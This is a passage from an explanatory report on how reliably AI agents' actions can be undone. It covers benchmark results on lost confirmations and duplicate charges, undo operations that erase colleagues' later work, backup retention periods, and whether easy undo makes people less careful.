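Sometimes an agent can't tell what there is to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business tasks such as renewing a subscription. Each task was run once normally and once with a fault, in which the server performed the action but its confirmation never arrived. Agents completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. Of the tasks they could complete normally, they got only 46.7 per cent right when the confirmation was lost. Simply retrying produced duplicates, such as a second charge, in 53.3 per cent of trials.

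Keeping a log on the agent's side hardly helped, because the log couldn't show whether the server had acted. Attaching a unique key to each request worked much better where the server recognised repeated keys, raising the rate of correct recovery from 40 to 100 per cent for subscription renewals and from 65 to 100 per cent for wire transfers. The main tests used two small models, but Sah and colleagues found a similar gap with commercial ones. In both this case and Railway's, the most reliable fix was in the system that received the request.

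### Undoing over other people's work

Undoing an agent's action can also erase work that someone has done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then simulated a colleague adding a paragraph elsewhere in it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the colleague's paragraph in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the method stopped and left the decision to a person.

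The same thing happened with shared code. An agent saved a set of changes, a colleague saved another on top, and the researchers ran the usual command for undoing the latest set. The command removed the colleague's changes from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared it with the original would have passed.

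These tests used small, artificial examples, and none of the later changes happened while the undo was running. A real company has more people and systems. Suppose the furniture company's agent mistakenly cuts every price by 90 per cent, and 300 customers place orders before anyone notices. Restoring the price list takes a second, but the company still has to decide whether to honour the orders. PocketOS's customers had spent a weekend rebuilding their bookings by the time Railway recovered the data, so somebody presumably had to combine the two sets of records.

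Undo becomes less useful as time passes, even within the recovery period. A company gains more from noticing mistakes quickly than from keeping deleted data for longer, at least when people are actively using the system.

### Mistakes found after the period ends

The length of the recovery period matters more for data that nobody uses every day. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends at six on Sunday evening, before most staff return to work. Staff may not notice for months that a standby server is missing, and by then Railway would have discarded even the oldest monthly copy.

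Errors inside the data can last even longer. If an agent rounds every invoice down, the error may go unnoticed until the annual audit. Meanwhile, each new backup contains the wrong figures, and the older backups with the correct figures expire.

A company can keep copies for longer, but it has to pay for the storage and may have promised customers to erase their data. A sensible compromise is to match the period to how often people use each system. Two days may be enough for a bookings database, while the emergency systems need a copy that lasts at least until the next emergency drill.

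### Whether easy undo makes people careless

People who know they can reverse an action may check it less carefully. GoEX deliberately has users review results instead of commands. An agent can also reasonably ask less often when the possible loss is smaller. But people and agents may become less careful than the undo justifies, or rely on an undo that nobody has fully tested, as Grigorev did.

Neither the tests of Cordon nor Waghmare and Sufi's replay measured whether people or agents take more risks when they can undo an action. The related evidence is mixed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent asked users less often when they could correct it, but the researchers had designed it to take corrections into account. The ordinary agents in Ji and colleagues' tests barely adjusted to the damage an action could do, so being able to undo it might not change their behaviour much. Some developers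 encourage agents to undo actions. The agent's instructions in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) include the advice that rolling back is "usually cheaper than patching a bad trajectory". It concerns when to abandon a failed attempt and doesn't show that agents become careless.

In the cloud bill example, a mistaken deletion cost $200,000, while a mistaken stop that an engineer could reverse cost $500. If the undo always works, carelessness would have to make mistakes 400 times as common before the company was worse off. If the undo fails one time in ten, the average loss rises to $20,450, and mistakes would only have to become about ten times as common. A company that plans to supervise its agents less because it can undo their actions should first find out how often the undo fails.
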